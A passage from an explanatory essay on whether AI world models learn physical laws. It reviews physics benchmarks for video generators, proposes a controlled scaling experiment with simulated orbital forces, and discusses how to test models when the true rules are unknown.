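These results don't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which requires competence at a wide range of goals, because each of these agents had only one goal. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also note that an agent might store predictive information in the networks that choose actions and estimate rewards, which their score doesn't measure. They did not vary data or model size, so the study can't show whether increasing either would close the gap.

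### Physics tests of video generators

Video generators are the largest models people call world models, and researchers can usually test only the models' output. One approach compares a generated video with a recording of the same event. Motamed's Physics-IQ test does this for 66 real experiments, each filmed twice. A model continues the video of each experiment for five seconds, and a score of 100 means the generated video matches the first recording as well as the second recording does.

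Rädsch, Asano and colleagues published *Physics-IQ Verified*, a corrected version of the Physics-IQ test, in June 2026. They found unclear instructions or irrelevant movement in the recordings for more than half of the original test items. Given the original instructions, for example, one model added a hand touching a rubber duck that was supposed to sit still. On the corrected test, six models scored between 25.3 (P-Video) and 34.8 (Grok Imagine Video). The corrections changed which model scored higher in 4 of the 15 pairs.

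The same product's score can also change over time. With the original instructions and the corrected recordings, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the four April runs varied by less than a point, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Better instructions raised the April score to 26.5, partly by reducing unwanted camera movement.

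Later models have done somewhat better. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) reports a score of 43.6 on the corrected test for a model with 16 billion parameters after additional training on physics. The same model scored 36.0 with shorter instructions, so the wording accounts for a large part of the result. A version that received a video clip instead of one image scored 45.1.

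Comparing a generated video with a recording is a flawed test because the video can obey the laws of physics and still differ from the recording. It can also look similar to the recording but show the wrong motion. *RigidBench* (August 2026) tested eight models and found that the two Seedance 2.0 models followed the true paths of objects most closely, but their images were the least similar to the reference videos.

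*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 7, 2026) measures physical relationships directly in generated videos. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed and the strength of gravity, so the evaluator needs only the shape of the path in pixels. The benchmark has 40 such tasks. A language model that accepts images first checks whether the objects stay visible and continuous. This check makes up 15% of the score. The physical measurement makes up the other 85% and counts only if the video passes the check.

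Across 1,280 videos from eight models, Seedance 2.5 had the highest average score, 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9. CogVideoX1.5 had the lowest, 18.8. Scores varied even more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| Water settling to one level in connected vessels | 93.1 | 99.0 |
| Light reflecting from a surface | 0 | 96.2 |
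| Water level as floating ice melts | 0 | 95.6 |
| Free fall | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| Water level as ice containing a stone melts | 0 | 15.0 |

Every free-fall video passed the visual check, but the average score was only 26.6. A passing video earns 12 to 15 points for visual consistency alone, so the physical measurement averaged about 14 to 17 out of 100. The ball fell smoothly in the videos, but the distance it fell did not grow with the square of the time.

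The two ice tasks come close to a flip test. When plain ice melts in fresh water, the level stays the same. When the ice contains a stone, the level falls, because the stone displaces less water once it sinks than it did while the ice held it up. Seedance 2.5 scored 95.6 on plain ice and 15.0 on ice with a stone, and all eight models scored zero on the physical part of the stone task. A model that always kept the water level the same would produce the same pattern. Seedance may not have done this, but passing one task in such a pair is weak evidence that a model has learned a physical law.

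The measuring tools seem sound on clean input. Simple animations that Gao and colleagues drew to obey the laws scored 97.5 on the physical measurement. On generated videos, the evaluator ranked pairs the same way as a human judge 51.6% of the time, and people agreed with one another only 56.6% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. *PVBench* (2026), also from October, reaches a similar conclusion with different tasks. The six generators it tested scored much lower on physics than on visual quality or on matching the prompt, and Seedance 2.5 again came first.

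Together, these tests are strong evidence that current video generators haven't recovered many ordinary physical laws. They are much weaker evidence about whether scaling would help. The models differ in many ways besides size, so an improvement from one product to the next could support any of the positions.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment needs a world with known rules and a design that changes one thing at a time. The orbit laws would be a good starting point. Researchers could film objects in three simulated worlds, one with inverse-square attraction, one with the linear restoring force and one with a weighted average of the two. The average has a longer formula than either law alone, so a bias toward short formulas can't favor the correct law in all three.

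In each world, they would train video models with every combination of the following settings:

- 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million clips;
- circular orbits at radius 1 only, varied launches between radii 1 and 1.5, or varied launches between radii 1 and 2;
- 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion parameters.

This gives 27 combinations in each world. Training each one from five random starting points, to expose underspecification, takes 405 runs across all the worlds, 135 of them with the largest model. Guo and colleagues used 3.14 petaflop-days to train their model with 1 billion parameters. At the same amount per run, the 135 largest runs would take about 420 petaflop-days, or fourteen months on one machine doing a million billion operations a second.

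The number of clips has to stay fixed when the variety of launches changes, or the experiment could not separate the effects of quantity and variety. Each network should train until its error on held-out clips stops falling, because large models can lag behind small ones early in training. The researchers should pick the final version by predictive fit alone, as a developer without access to the rules would.

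Researchers would release objects from rest at radii of 1.25, 2 and 3 and measure their acceleration in the generated videos. At radius 3, outside all the training data, the two basic laws give inward accelerations of 1/9 and 3. The researchers would also check latent rollout consistency, edit the represented state, and compare the nearest neighbours of separately trained networks. They should give the same clips to a simple learner that already has the list of possible laws. If even that learner can't find the right law, a network's failure is not evidence about scale.

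The positions predict different results for the error in the law.

| Change | Scale leads to the true structure | Shortcuts persist | Recovery only under stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More clips, same launches | Error keeps falling | Error falls for familiar launches only | Error falls only if the launches already separate the laws |
| More varied launches, same number of clips | Error falls everywhere as the networks become more alike | Error falls inside the new range and stays high at radius 3 | Error drops once the launches separate all the laws that the learner considers |
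| Larger networks, same clips | Error falls even at radius 3 | Error at radius 3 stays high | Error falls only where a better fit requires a better law |
| Networks agree more closely | Their shared law becomes more accurate | They can share the same wrong law | Agreement is evidence of the law only where the data separate the candidates |

With circular orbits only, the clips from all three worlds are identical. Every network must therefore make the same predictions in all three, apart from random differences between runs, and can be right in at most one. This setting measures only inductive bias. If larger networks converged more closely on one law here, that would support the claim that scale brings convergence, but it would also show that the convergence need not be toward the truth.

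Comparing network sizes at radius 3 would best distinguish the first two positions. Kang and colleagues ran a version of this test with balls moving at constant speed, and larger models did no better outside the training range. The new experiment would add forces, a wider range of model sizes and three different worlds. If models succeeded at radius 3 in all three, it would be hard to argue that they were only imitating the nearest clip. If error stayed flat from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, that would be strong evidence against the view that larger models move toward the true structure.

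The third position is harder to test outside the training range, because its prediction depends on which laws the network can express. Launches up to radius 1.5 determine the law at every radius if the network can express only weighted averages of the two laws, but they place few limits on the force at radius 3 if it can express any smooth force. Researchers would need to specify in advance which laws the network can express, or supporters of this position could explain any result afterwards.

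Huh and colleagues could object that orbits are one narrow task and that their hypothesis covers systems with many tasks. A second version should therefore add other objects, written descriptions of the same scenes and ordinary video, and keep the same release test. All sides should agree beforehand on what counts as recovery. An average squared error below 0.01 between radii 1 and 2 would be a reasonable limit, since the best guaranteed error without an informative experiment is 0.31 for the two basic laws.

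### When nobody knows the true rules

Nobody has a complete list of the true variables behind real video, medicine or an economy, so researchers can't check a model's latent variables against one. They can still run experiments and compare the outcomes with the model's predictions. For example, a robot can push the same object with two different forces and record how the outcome changes, even if nobody knows the law of friction for that surface.

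They can also check whether a model's predictions are compatible with one another. In *OneWorld*, He, Ding and Yang (2026) point out that videos of different actions in one scene can each look plausible while implying different friction or mass. Suppose a model shows a box sliding 1 metre after a push that starts it at 2 metres per second. With constant friction, the distance grows with the square of the speed, so a box that starts at 3 metres per second should slide 2.25 metres. If the model shows 1.5 metres, at least one of its videos is wrong, and this check doesn't require measuring the friction. However, a model can be consistent and still false, since the restoring force gives compatible predictions in a world where gravity holds.

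*MultiEcho* (2026) proposes studying the trained model itself. Researchers vary the physical conditions given to a frozen model and map how its output responds, before choosing a physical quantity to compare the output with. The map can reveal a regular rule inside the model, even if that rule is not a real law, and it shows where a laboratory experiment would be most informative.

Latent rollout consistency is useful here too, because it requires only recorded observations and actions. But we can't check whether the representation contains the whole state, so a model that ignores something important could still score well.

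Researchers could also adapt Yuan and Liu's method of choosing releases. They could train several models on the same records, find the affordable experiment where the models' predictions differ most relative to the measurement noise, and run it. The models should have different designs and built-in assumptions, because five copies of one network might all predict the same wrong force.

Sometimes conditions already vary without an experiment. Astronomers can't change the planets' orbits, but the planets orbit the sun at different distances. Under the linear restoring force, every planet would take the same time to complete an orbit. Under inverse-square attraction, Saturn, at about 9.6 times Earth's distance, should take about 29.6 years, and it takes 29.5. Passive records of several planets can therefore distinguish the two laws, but records of one circular orbit could not, no matter how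 many there were.
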